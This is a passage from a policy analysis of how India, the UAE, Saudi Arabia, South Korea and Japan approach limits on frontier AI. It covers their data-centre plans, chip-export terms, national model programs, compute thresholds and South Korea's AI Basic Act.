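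India could have asked for such a rule earlier that month, when it hosted the leaders of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes China. Their declaration called for access, safety and cooperation, but not for restraint on frontier development. In *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not*, the journalist Mithun MK (2026) urged India to propose a temporary pause that outsiders could verify, with agreed capability levels that would trigger more testing or a halt. He added that the pause must not become a way for American and Chinese companies to preserve their lead. A week later, the ministry's officials took a different position.

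### From guidelines towards a law

On 8 October Vaishnaw announced that the government would consult on an AI law after all. Two weeks later he explained that the risks had "crossed a threshold", and called for "some equivalent of stopping things if they go out of control". He said any rules would have to be "globally aligned", and offered the nuclear industry as a model because countries had agreed on principles for it. He said India would join similar talks on AI as one of the world's "top three or top four AI ecosystems".

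Vaishnaw's example is surprising because India has stayed outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty for more than half a century. He seems to have meant the nuclear industry's shared safety principles, which India can accept without accepting second-class status. Modi had similarly proposed common standards and testing frameworks at Evian, where he pointed to the global rules for aviation and shipping.

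Officials told NDTV that one option for the new law was "a vetting process before it rolls out" for the most capable models (*India Weighs US-Style Frontier AI Safeguards As Government Prepares New Law*). The government could define those models by training compute, tested abilities or both. If officials could block a model's release, this would be a frontier limit in the strict sense. At either the European or the Californian threshold, it would apply to foreign developers but not to Sarvam's present models.

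It would also work against India's other demand. A company that had to wait for approval in India might release its model there late or not at all, just when Indian banks wanted to use it to look for security flaws in their own systems.

The government may not go that far. Hindustan Times interpreted Vaishnaw's remarks as leaning towards rules on harm rather than licences. Its article *As it readies AI consultation paper, MeitY weighs sector-specific approach* reported that officials were still drafting the consultation paper in early November, and that one of them worried strict rules from the ministry would affect every industry at once.

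In these speeches and briefings, India does not mention a cap on training compute or take a position on a new international agency with power over developers. Officials may oppose a cap, or they may have seen no need to decide on one so far above anything India trains.

### How well India fits the claim

The claim that states closest to the frontier resist limits most implies that India, whose models are far behind, should resist little. India's position on testing is consistent with this. Modi asked for common testing frameworks, and officials are considering pre-release vetting that would place almost no burden on Indian developers. But this is weak evidence for the claim, because France has a stronger developer than India and has also come to favour testing.

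A freeze would be a better test of the claim. Jaishankar's words suggest that India would not sign one readily, although the claim implies that it should, since it has little prospect of matching the leaders soon. He objects to any arrangement that denies a country its own models, whatever its chances of building good ones, and a freeze would hold India at its present rank by rule.

India's refusal to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't clearly confirm this, because India was then within a few years of its first nuclear test and had a nuclear option to protect as well as a principle.

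India's distance from the frontier also depends on the measure. ANI's report cites a Stanford ranking that puts India third in the world for AI competitiveness, which fits Vaishnaw's "top three or top four". In September his ministry had cited India's distance from the frontier as its reason not to pause. The two statements are compatible, because Vaishnaw's concerns the whole AI economy and the ministry's concerns only the largest models. But they suggest that India will emphasize its high rank when governments choose who writes the rules, and its distance from the frontier when they choose who must slow down.

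## What are the UAE and Saudi Arabia building, and what would a limit cost them?

The UAE and Saudi Arabia have centred their AI programs on running AI models for the rest of the world, which Indian officials hope their country will do too. Both Gulf states have cheap energy and rich state funds, but neither makes advanced chips, so both need the US government's permission to buy them.

CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index kept by a Washington security think tank, attributes nearly two-thirds of the world's disclosed sovereign AI investment to the UAE and Japan. Its totals combine announced plans with money already spent, so they are a better measure of what countries intend to build than of what they have built.

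### The UAE's companies and models

G42 is the main Emirati AI company. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president, controls G42, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. G42's subsidiary Core42 developed Jais, a model for Arabic and English. MGX, the Abu Dhabi investment company that is also backing the campus near Paris, is a separate firm. Zawya's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) describes G42 and MGX as investors in chips, AI laboratories and computing infrastructure.

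Public research bodies train models too. The Technology Innovation Institute, which belongs to the Abu Dhabi government, released the open-weight model Falcon 180B in 2023. It has 180 billion parameters, and the institute trained it on 3.5 trillion tokens, which comes to

6 × 180 billion × 3.5 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

That is well below the EU's threshold for systemic risk but almost four times the ceiling in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. The treaty would therefore forbid the UAE from repeating a training run it did in 2023. The Falcon models of the next two years were much smaller.

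The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) makes the K2 models, and the one on the Artificial Analysis index scored far below South Korea's best model. *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says* (Cabral, 2026) nevertheless presents Jais and K2 Think as signs that the UAE can compete. The UAE's AI minister, Omar Al Olama, said the country exports its models so that countries unable to build their own can use them. He also expects the market to consolidate around "a few predominant models in the world". If he is right, hosting those models is a safer business for the UAE than trying to make one.

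The state oil company, ADNOC, already uses both kinds. Its ENERGYai system runs on a language model with 70 billion parameters and draws on more than fifty years of company data. On 2 November 2026 ADNOC announced a partnership with G42 and OpenAI and said it would use OpenAI's platform to coordinate production and trading, according to UA.News' *Od ropy naftowej po sztuczną inteligencję* (2026).

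Abu Dhabi's government also has its own cloud, which Oracle operates. CNAS lists it as running, with more than 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. If each performed 10¹⁵ operations a second, 4,000 chips would take 29 days to perform 10²⁵ operations and more than nine months to perform 10²⁶.

### The campus in Abu Dhabi

The UAE-US AI Campus is a plan for up to 5 gigawatts of data centres on 26 square kilometres near Abu Dhabi. Its first phase, Stargate UAE, is a 1-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. The rest is still only planned, as the adviser Andrea Zanon points out in The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026).

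The first 200 megawatts of the UAE-US AI campus in Abu Dhabi were due in 2026. In May the UAE's ambassador to Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, said the first advanced chips had arrived, according to Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026). By August the builder, Khazna Data Centers, had enclosed two 100-megawatt buildings and was installing equipment. Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026) quotes a Khazna executive who expected to hand over capacity to customers before the end of the year.

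Zawya cites officials who promised 500 megawatts by then, but a figure of 200 megawatts is consistent with the two buildings. In late October, Zanon still found it unclear how far the first phase had progressed. None of these accounts describes any part of the campus as operating.

The cost is uncertain too. Reuters puts the first gigawatt at $30 billion, while Al Olama gave "more than $30 billion" for all five gigawatts. The Reuters figure is more plausible, because Al Olama's implies only about $6 billion per gigawatt. Nandlall reports in *Sovereign AI strategies are converging on bottleneck blueprints* that SoftBank's first phase in France will cost €45 billion for 3.1 gigawatts, or about €15 billion per gigawatt.

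The campus also needs new power stations. The UAE used about 173 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, of which data centres used 3. One gigawatt running at full load for a year uses 8.8 terawatt-hours, so Stargate UAE alone would need almost three times as much electricity as all existing data centres in the country. The full campus would add a quarter to national consumption. State companies are building a solar and battery project that should deliver a constant gigawatt from 2027, and a 1-gigawatt gas plant specifically for data centres. Zanon thinks the UAE's advantage is that the state plans the power stations, the grid and much of the demand together, whereas an American developer can wait years for a grid connection.

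Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, says the campus's first gigawatt can connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced models. Al Otaiba describes a larger market, "roughly half the world's population", but like Ellison he is describing inference rather than training.

### Chips on American terms

In a May 2025 deal with the United States, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's American data centres in return for Nvidia processors and other technology, according to Reuters. A US rule that took effect on 10 July 2026, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), sets out who in the UAE may receive advanced chips without a licence. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026) names the companies.

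| Recipient in the UAE | Terms for advanced AI chips |
|---|---|
| Government agencies | no licence needed; state-owned companies, contractors and grantees do not count as agencies |
| G42 and Core42 | no licence needed until 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | no licence needed |
| MGX | licence needed, with a promise of favourable review |
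| Other companies | licence needed, unless the US Commerce Department approves the company |

By the April deadline, Core42 and G42, which the UAE's national security adviser controls, must either become US companies or apply for approval to stay on the list. The department decides case by case, according to American security and foreign-policy interests. The Technology Innovation Institute and MBZUAI are not among the named recipients, so their access depends on whether they count as government agencies.

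The department gave mainly strategic reasons for the rule. It cited the UAE's help during the American and Israeli strikes on Iran, and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). The reported conditions concern who holds the chips and whether smugglers could divert them, and do not limit the models that anyone trains.

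The Chatham House study *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) lists aligning with a superpower and hedging among four possible strategies for a middle power. Al Otaiba said, "The UAE is all in on American tech. We are not hedging." In November 2026 the UAE joined the United States and eight other countries in a declaration on protecting sensitive AI technology from unauthorised transfer or misuse. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists India, Japan and South Korea among the signatories, but not Saudi Arabia.

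### War and the data centres

Alignment with the United States has also made the data centres targets. After American and Israeli strikes on Iran began in February 2026, Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March these attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. In April Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a potential target and showed a map of the site, which is near an air base that houses American troops.

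Khazna says its own data centres kept working throughout and construction never stopped. But six people familiar with the plans told Reuters in September that the UAE was revising the 5-gigawatt campus. Four of them said it would probably become a network of sites across the country. Officials were considering air defences, underground buildings and, for the most sensitive data, halls inside mountains. G42 responded that work was progressing as planned. That may be true of the first phase, which the sources expected to continue with some added protection.

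Zanon notes that large training runs work best when the chips sit close together. Inference, which means running a trained model to answer users' questions, can be split across many separate buildings. By spreading out the sites, the war is therefore pushing the later phases towards inference, which would reduce how much the UAE could lose from a cap on training. Spreading them out also makes each gigawatt more expensive, because every site needs its own grid connection, cooling and backup power.

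The conflict has also reached Saudi Arabia. On 10 October a Houthi attack on Riyadh's airport killed at least 13 people, and the government postponed its annual investment conference, where the head of the country's main AI company had been due to speak, until the following year.

### Humain

Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund (PIF), launched that company, Humain, in May 2025 with Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman as chairman. On 1 November 2026 the state oil company Aramco acquired 49% and the PIF kept 51%, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure*. A state infrastructure fund is also providing up to $667 million for chips and grid connections. Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, wants to rely less on shareholders' money, but much of the financing still comes from the Saudi state.

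Humain plans 3 gigawatts of data centres by 2030 and more than 6 by 2034, and has announced many deals of widely varying size towards that goal. The table takes the oldest deal from Amwal's *هُومَان تتسلم أول شحنة من أحدث رقاقات الذكاء الاصطناعي من NVIDIA*, the October order from The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026), the AMD deal from Asharq Al-Awsat's *«هيوماين» و«إيه إم دي» تطوران بنية للذكاء الاصطناعي بـ250 ميغاواط في السعودية* (2026), and the deal with the first international anchor tenant from EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026).

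| Partner | Size | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, November 2025 | up to 600,000 processors over three years | plan | Amwal |
| xAI | a site of more than 500 MW | plan | Amwal |
| Amazon Web Services | up to 150,000 processors | plan | Amwal |
| Nvidia, October 2026 | up to 84 MW, about 27,000 processors | 14 MW from late 2026; the rest from mid-2027, subject to final agreements | The National |
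| AMD | up to 250 MW within two to three years | starting with 25 MW | Asharq Al-Awsat |
| Nebius, an AI cloud company | up to 50 MW at Oxagon, on the Red Sea | preliminary; from late 2027 | EnterpriseAM |

The October order from Nvidia covers less than 5% of the 600,000 processors in the earlier plan. Humain is aiming for 1.7 gigawatts in 2027, but only three parts of that have both a stated size and a near date: 84 megawatts from Nvidia, the first 25 megawatts from AMD, and 100 megawatts under construction at Oxagon. Together they come to about an eighth of the target. The larger deals would have to supply nearly all the rest within about a year.

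Some of Humain's capacity is already in use. TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin’s Humain flexes its AI muscle* (2026) reported in September that Humain's cloud of Nvidia systems was serving government and business customers, and that a cluster of AMD chips was also live. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, called that cluster her company's largest for inference outside the United States but did not give its size. The American software company Adobe is moving some regional work onto Humain's Qualcomm chips. According to The National's *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco* (2026), Amazon's separate Saudi cloud region, first announced in 2024, was due to open by the end of 2026.

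Humain has built an Arabic assistant, Humain Chat, on its own language model, ALLaM, for a potential market of more than 400 million speakers. It is using Nvidia's open Nemotron models to train the assistant and has agreed with Mistral to develop sovereign AI for Saudi Arabia and the region. A model built with this much foreign help can still be valuable to Arabic speakers, but it does not bring Saudi Arabia close to the frontier.

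A frontier model could still come out of a Saudi data centre. The October order reserves 50 megawatts for an unnamed American client's "advanced AI workloads". Humain's figures imply about 300 of Nvidia's next-generation processors per megawatt, so the client would have around 15,000. Even at roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second each, they would reach California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP in 77 days. The client may want them only for inference. If it does train such a model, the American developer will own it and Saudi Arabia will be paid rent for the computing power.

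### What a cap would cost a landlord

A state that hosts other people's computing would lose tenants under a cap on training. How many it would lose depends on how much of their chip use is training rather than inference, and there is no agreed figure for that share. Su says inference has overtaken training as the industry's main workload. Nandlall, a consultant, thinks most of the capital countries have announced for sovereign AI is going toward capacity for frontier training, although he expects most of the economic value to come from inference.

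Take a campus of 1 gigawatt, the planned size of Stargate UAE, and suppose that tenants use between 20% and 60% of it for training. At 300 processors per megawatt it holds 300,000, of which 60,000 to 180,000 do training. Suppose also that a full campus earns $10 billion a year, a figure invented for the example. If a cap stops training there and the owner cannot find new tenants for part of the space, then

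annual loss = $10 billion × training share × part of the training space left empty.

| Training share | A quarter of the training space stays empty | All of it stays empty |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $0.5 billion | $2 billion |
| 60% | $1.5 billion | $6 billion |

Whether a cap would stop training depends on its level. Under a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, 60,000 processors could run for more than six months before a single model reached the limit, so most training would continue. The same processors would reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in under five hours. A tenant could still do smaller runs with approval, but would hardly need a gigawatt campus for them.

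The table leaves out changes in rents. A low cap would free training chips everywhere at once, and their owners would all look for inference customers. If that competition cut rents by 20%, the smallest loss in the table would rise from $0.5 billion to $2.4 billion, because the owner would earn less on every processor, including those never used for training. Growing demand from users might prevent that fall. Developers that cannot train larger models might also run their existing models for longer on each question, which would use some of the freed chips.

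A required test before release would cost much less. If it delayed a new model by a month, and the campus lost 10% of its inference business during that month, the loss would be $33–67 million, assuming 40–80% of the campus serves users. Even that may be too high, since tenants can keep running their previous models during the delay. The developer bears most of the cost of testing, and in the Gulf the developer of a frontier model would nearly always be foreign.

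Contracts would also protect the hosts for a while. Humain plans to sign up customers before it builds and to raise money against their commitments. A tenant that has promised to pay for ten years must pay even if a treaty leaves its chips idle. So a cap would mainly affect the phases that nobody has financed yet, which in Abu Dhabi means 4 of the 5 gigawatts. The UAE could cancel those phases without abandoning much, but it would lose growth it is counting on as it shifts its economy away from oil.

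An American restriction on the models themselves, like the one on Anthropic's in June 2026, could hurt the Gulf states more than any cap. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) concludes that middle powers can realistically control where and how models run, but cannot train frontier models at the leaders' pace. That control is worth little to a Gulf data center owner if the AI company renting the data center may not serve foreigners. A similar order against OpenAI's models would threaten Abu Dhabi's inference business, which would remain legal under even the lowest cap.

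### What the two governments have said

Al Olama, the UAE's AI minister, told a UN meeting on AI in July 2026 that tyrannical AI was avoidable, and stressed above all that countries must have access to the technology and its infrastructure (Combs, 2026, *Tyrannical AI can be avoided, UAE minister tells UN*). This resembles India's position, except that the UAE hopes to sell the infrastructure.

In September the UAE endorsed the Finnish and Norwegian call for control of frontier models, including mandatory testing before release. Its reasons are unclear. The state news agency WAM's report, *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026), covers the UN secretary-general's reaction but gives no Emirati view. One possible reason is economic, since mandatory testing would cost the UAE little and might reassure foreign customers about the models it hosts. The endorsement was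 also consistent with the promise that G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute had already made in Seoul to publish safety frameworks.

The endorsement is slight evidence against the Vassal's Wager, which predicts that a closely allied state will follow its patron. The UAE signed two months after receiving its new chip privileges, although the Hindustan Times did not list the United States among the signatories. But the call is not binding, and a cap that the United States opposed would be a much harder test of Emirati independence, particularly with G42's approval expiring in April 2027.

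Saudi Arabia's position is harder to establish. Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026) names most of the September call's endorsers, including the UAE and Bahrain but not Saudi Arabia. This absence is poor evidence that Saudi Arabia opposes testing, because it also stayed out of the Paris declaration after accepting the stronger Seoul text.

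At home, both governments began with voluntary principles. Saudi Arabia's data and AI authority published AI ethics principles in 2023, and the UAE issued a charter on developing and using AI in 2024. Neither document caps training or lets an official block a model's release. A Saudi draft law of April 2025, the Global AI Hub Law, would let foreign governments and companies keep data in Saudi data centres under the law of another country. This would make the kingdom more attractive as a place to host data, but give it less say over what foreign customers do in its data centres.

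## How close to the frontier are South Korea and Japan, and what limits do their laws set?

South Korea and Japan are both American allies with large chip industries, and both governments pay domestic companies to train language models. South Korea has better models and a stricter law. Its AI Basic Act puts duties on developers that use more than a set amount of training compute, while Japan's AI Promotion Act has no compute threshold and no penalties. If states nearer the frontier resisted limits more, one would expect Japan to have the stricter law.

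### The Korean model competition

South Korea's science ministry launched a competition in June 2025 to produce a national foundation model. The target was at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (2026). The ministry had too few processors to support many teams properly, so it planned to eliminate some teams at each stage and concentrate resources on the rest.

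| Stage | Teams | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Selection, August 2025 | 15 applicants | Naver Cloud, NC AI, SK Telecom, LG AI Research and Upstage chosen |
| Round one, January 2026 | those five | Naver Cloud and NC AI eliminated; Motif Technologies added afterwards |
| Round two, August 2026 | SK Telecom, LG, Upstage and Motif | Motif eliminated |
| Round three, due in February 2027 | SK Telecom, LG and Upstage | two finalists to be chosen |

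Round one led to a dispute about what counts as a Korean model. NC AI was eliminated for poor performance. Naver had scored well, but the ministry disqualified it because its model's vision encoder, the component that turns images into data the model can process, used weights (trained parameters) from Qwen, an open model by the Chinese company Alibaba. Vice minister Ryu Je-myung said developers could borrow open-source designs but had to train the weights again from scratch, according to The Korea Herald's *Korea’s sovereign AI push stumbles over ‘from scratch’ rule*. Naver answered that it had built the core of the model itself and could replace the encoder at any time. Other engineers pointed out that borrowing such parts is normal industry practice, and some observers wondered whether an American encoder would have caused the same dispute.

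The ministry's rule makes sense if the aim is to train engineers who can build every part of a model. It does less for security of supply, because Alibaba cannot switch off weights that Naver has already downloaded. The rule also covers only the model, so a team could train entirely on processors from Nvidia, an American company, and still qualify as independent.

Two teams had been eliminated instead of one, so the ministry looked for a replacement (Korea JoongAng Daily, *Naver, NC consortiums eliminated from gov't AI foundation model competition*, 2026) and later chose Motif. Motif's elimination in round two led to the second dispute. Benchmark tests counted for 40 points in that round, a panel of experts for 35 and users for 25. Motif received the lowest total, although it had the best score of the teams on the Artificial Analysis index (Lee, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive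 next cut*, 2026). It objected and asked the ministry to publish the detailed scores and criteria (Lee, *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*, 2026). The ministry defended its weighting, and the other three teams were still in the competition in October.

LG, by contrast, came first with the experts and the public but last of the four on benchmarks. It finished third overall, behind SK Telecom (70.6 points) and Upstage (69.9). The official target was a share of the leading models' performance, and by that measure the ministry removed its best team. There is still a case for giving people's judgement more weight than test scores when the model is meant for Korean offices and factories. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, said in August that the evaluation system was behind global standards.

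None of the three remaining teams was near 95% of the leading model's score, which in August was about 60 points on the index. They reached between 49% and 59%, and Upstage's entry had 37 points (its Solar Pro 4 scored higher but was apparently a separate model). Motif had reached 75%. These percentages don't measure ability precisely, but the gap is too large for that to matter much.

In November, LG made a newer model, K-EXAONE 2.5, free to the public and claimed a gain of more than 70% across 24 tests in eight weeks. On one test of office automation, its score rose from 16.9 to 74.6. LG also published results on four tests of agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in several steps. The model narrowly beat China's DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on three of them and lost to another Chinese model, GLM-5.3, on three. Lee Seung-woo (2026), in *LG AI 'K-엑사원 2.0', 中 딥시크 따라잡았다...한국형 소버린 AI도 성장중*,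 warns that LG ran these tests itself and chose DeepSeek's light model for comparison rather than its best one. LG also cut the number of supported languages from ten to two. Such a large jump in eight weeks may partly reflect training aimed at this kind of test.

### A second project for the frontier

By autumn 2026 the government had decided that the competition could not produce a frontier model. Officials said that Anthropic's Claude Mythos, previewed in April, had changed the scale of the race. Bae wrote in September that the gap between countries with frontier AI and those without it "could become far wider than it is today". In October his ministry announced a separate frontier project to run alongside the competition.

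The state will invest 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) in return for shares, and the participating companies must match it. Of the state's money, 3.9 trillion won is for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin processors and 800 billion won is for training data (Nam, 2026, *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*). The processor budget comes to about $290,000 per processor, so it presumably also covers servers, networking and other equipment. The data budget is meant to buy about a trillion tokens of high-quality data. SK Telecom's first competition model, A.X K1, was trained on ten times as many tokens, so the money is evidently for data that a company cannot simply collect from the web.

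The competition had offered each finalist 1,000 processors. If each processor performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, 1,000 would take more than three years to perform 10²⁶ operations, and 10,000 would take less than four months. Ryu said the competing companies themselves had asked for resources to go to one effort instead of several.

His target for the frontier AI project is modest. He said that competing on equal terms with the richest American companies would be unrealistic, but that a model close to China's best would be within reach (full interview in Ahn (2026), *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"*). Given that aim, South Korea would lose little from a cap at the leaders' present level, though it would still lose from a freeze.

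Two academics doubt that South Korea needs both programs. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) quotes Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University, who expects companies and public bodies to abandon the national model as soon as a better Korean one exists. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University points out that the competition was also supposed to produce a frontier model when it began, and that next year's frontier will be different again. He wants the ministry to say exactly what it is trying to build. Bae answers that factories and offices don't always need a huge model, and that cost, speed and security matter too. The finalists will be able to either join the frontier project or adapt their models to particular industries.

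### Processors and budgets

The frontier project's chips are part of a much larger buying program. In October 2025 Nvidia and the South Korean government announced plans for more than 260,000 chips: about 50,000 for public use, up to 50,000 each for Samsung, SK and Hyundai, and 60,000 for Naver. If they all worked on one model at 10¹⁵ operations a second each, they would perform 10²⁶ operations in four and a half days. The government's 50,000 alone would take a little over three weeks. All the chips will never work on one model, because they belong to five owners and the manufacturers want many of theirs for factories, cars and robots.

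Nandlall admires this approach. The South Korean government promised to secure its first 10,000 processors within a year, and he argues that direct purchases with set dates keep up with new generations of chips, while grant programs move more slowly because they depend on annual budgets. He is right about purchasing, but the competition shows that a state can buy chips quickly and still lose time deciding who may use them. By the end of the second round, more than a year had passed and three teams were still sharing the chips.

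South Korea's science ministry proposed an AI budget of 9.42 trillion won for 2027, 84.3% more than in 2026 (Seo's *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조* (2026)). The proposal also included 250 billion won for a free public chatbot service built on Korean models. In November President Lee Jae Myung told parliament that the whole government would spend 21.3 trillion won ($16 billion) on AI and semiconductors in 2027, nearly double the 2026 figure, and called the planned model "a national strategic asset" (The Straits Times' *South Korea to double spending on AI and chips in 2027* (2026)).

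Parliament passed the budget on 2 December. The summary of the ministry's outline in The Korea Times' *Science ministry's budget set at $22.5 bil. next year* (2026) doesn't list the frontier project separately, but it includes 4.6 trillion won for processors, data and training skilled people. The proposal had set aside almost exactly the same amount for these three purposes, so the project seems to have kept its full funding.

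### The AI Basic Act

South Korea's parliament passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, seven months after the country co-hosted the Seoul summit, and the act took effect on 22 January 2026. Most of the law concerns how AI is used. Companies must tell people when they are dealing with generative AI and label certain AI-made content. They also have duties for "high-impact" AI in ten areas, including energy, health care, criminal investigation, hiring and lending.

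A company must first check for itself whether its system counts as high-impact, which means that it is used in a listed area and has a serious effect on the outcome. In a column for iNews24, *'고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름* (2026), the lawyer Lee Keun-woo gives the example of hiring. A program that corrects spelling in applications helps the recruiter, but one that ranks the candidates in effect decides who is rejected, even if a person signs the final list. The provider of a high-impact system must manage its risks, protect users, be able to explain the main grounds for its results, and arrange human supervision.

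Article 32 contains the duties for frontier models. They apply to AI systems that took at least 10²⁶ FLOP to train, use the most advanced techniques of their time, and pose serious and widespread risks to life, safety or basic rights. The government set the compute threshold by decree. Developers must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, run a system for monitoring and handling safety incidents, and send the results to the ministry. When the law took effect, the ministry said that no model in the world met all the conditions. Outside estimates had already put a few American models above 10²⁶ FLOP, so the other conditions seem to have excluded them.

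Article 32 is not a frontier limit in the strict sense, because a developer that crosses the threshold needs no permission to train or release a model. The article requires developers to assess their own models but not to let anyone else test them, which is probably why Schwab and colleagues did not count it as a binding evaluation duty.

Enforcement is weak. The ministry can investigate a company and order it to stop or correct a violation. Fines go up to 30 million won, around $22,000, and a developer that neglects Article 32 can be fined only if it then ignores such an order. The government has also promised not to investigate or fine companies for at least the first year, though the duties still apply during that time, according to the column.

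### Does any Korean model reach the threshold?

No Korean model appears to come close. The best-documented one is A.X K1, which CNAS lists with 519 billion parameters, of which 33 billion are active on any token, and about 10 trillion tokens of training text. The total is

6 × 33 billion × 10 trillion ≈ 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

or 2% of the threshold. The hardware gives a way to check this. SK Telecom used between 1,024 and 1,536 of Nvidia's H200 chips for about 73 days. At 10¹⁵ operations a second each, they could have performed between 6.5 and 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, so the estimate implies that they ran at 20–31% of that speed, which is believable for a large training run.

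LG's K-EXAONE 2.0, with 750 billion parameters, is the largest entry. If it trained on 15 trillion tokens and used every parameter on every token, which models of this size usually don't do, the total would be 6.75 × 10²⁵ FLOP, still below the threshold. With a tenth of the parameters active, it would be 6.75 × 10²⁴. Motif, with 768 chips, is very probably below the threshold too.

So far this article of the law has imposed no duties on Korean model developers, but the frontier project could change that. If each of its 10,000 processors had a nominal speed of 4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieved half of it, together they would reach South Korea's threshold of 10²⁶ operations in 58 days. The promised year without fines ends in January at the earliest, and the project is due to begin in March 2027. The threshold may therefore start to affect a Korean developer just as the government becomes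 a shareholder in it. If ministers then raise the threshold or extend the grace period, that would be good evidence that states become less willing to accept rules as they get closer to the frontier.

### Pressure to loosen and to tighten

Companies have mostly struggled with other parts of the Act. By September 2026, the ministry's support desk had received 461 online questions, 212 of them about the transparency duties (Cho 2026, *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*). Only about ten companies had asked the ministry to confirm whether their system was high-impact.

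Members of parliament have proposed both loosening and tightening the Act. *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (Ahn, 2026) reports that they introduced nine bills to amend it between 22 June and 3 August. One would drop the labelling duty for minor edits such as colour correction. Another, from Kim Sung-won of the conservative People Power Party, would let the state designate and manage models that seriously threaten national security or public safety. If "manage" came to include blocking a model's release, South Korea would have a frontier limit in the strict sense.

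Such a limit would probably come through the Basic Act, because in November the national AI strategy committee told ministries to amend existing laws before proposing new ones. The committee also set up a superintelligence task force, which must identify ten tasks by June 2027, according to Segye Ilbo's *정부, AI 입법 기준 통일…초지능·사이버보안 등 7개 TF 가동*.

Science minister Bae opposes slowing AI development but not safety rules. When American executives began to call for a slower pace in September 2026, he said South Korea was in no position to slow down and should aim for responsible speed instead. Seoul Shinmun's *생명·안전 침해 땐 ‘AI 책임’ 부과* (2026) reports that his ministry was then revising its guidelines on high-impact AI because it believed clearer safeguards would let companies move faster. South Korea also has an AI Safety Institute, though it cannot stop a company from releasing a model. In June, the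 institute and OpenAI agreed to share methods for evaluating high-risk abilities and to develop tests suited to Korean language and society (Seoul Shinmun's *AI 속도전, 이제는 검증 경쟁이다* (2026)).

### What Japan is building

Japan spreads its support across more developers. Its main program for models is GENIAC, which the economy ministry started in February 2024. It pays part of selected developers' computing costs for projects lasting about six months. Nandlall describes it as compute in exchange for agreed results. The first round supported ten developers, and later rounds supported around twenty each. GENIAC doesn't eliminate teams in stages, so a weak project can end without a national argument, but no single team gets enough computing to approach the frontier.

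In the first round, the National Institute of Informatics, a public research body, trained a model with 172 billion parameters on 2.1 trillion tokens, and Preferred Networks, a Tokyo AI company, trained a model with 100 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens.

| Model | Estimated training compute | Share of South Korea's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred Networks' PLaMo-100B, Japan, 2024 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.2% |
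| National Institute of Informatics' 172B model, Japan, 2024 | 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2.2% |
| SK Telecom's A.X K1, South Korea, 2025–26 | 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2% |

A Japanese public institute used about as much raw compute as SK Telecom, a year earlier. The resulting models are not necessarily equally good, because A.X K1 uses only a small share of its parameters at a time, which let SK Telecom train it on almost five times as much text with about the same amount of compute. But the comparison suggests that a lack of computers explains less of Japan's distance from the frontier than the index scores might imply.

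Japan's public supercomputers are good by the standards of the six states. ABCI 3.0, which the national research institute AIST opened to users in January 2025, has 6,128 H200 chips. If one user had the whole machine and each chip performed 10¹⁵ operations a second, it would reach 10²⁶ operations in a little over six months. Fugaku was once the fastest supercomputer in the world, but it was built for scientific simulation and has no GPUs. Researchers did train a 13-billion-parameter language model on it.

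SoftBank has more computing power than the Japanese state. By mid-2025 it had over 10,000 Nvidia processors in Japan, as many as South Korea's frontier project will buy, though SoftBank's are older types. Its subsidiary SB Intuitions has built Sarashina, a Japanese model with 460 billion parameters. SoftBank is also one of OpenAI's largest investors and is building data centres in other countries, including France, so its interests may not always match Japan's.

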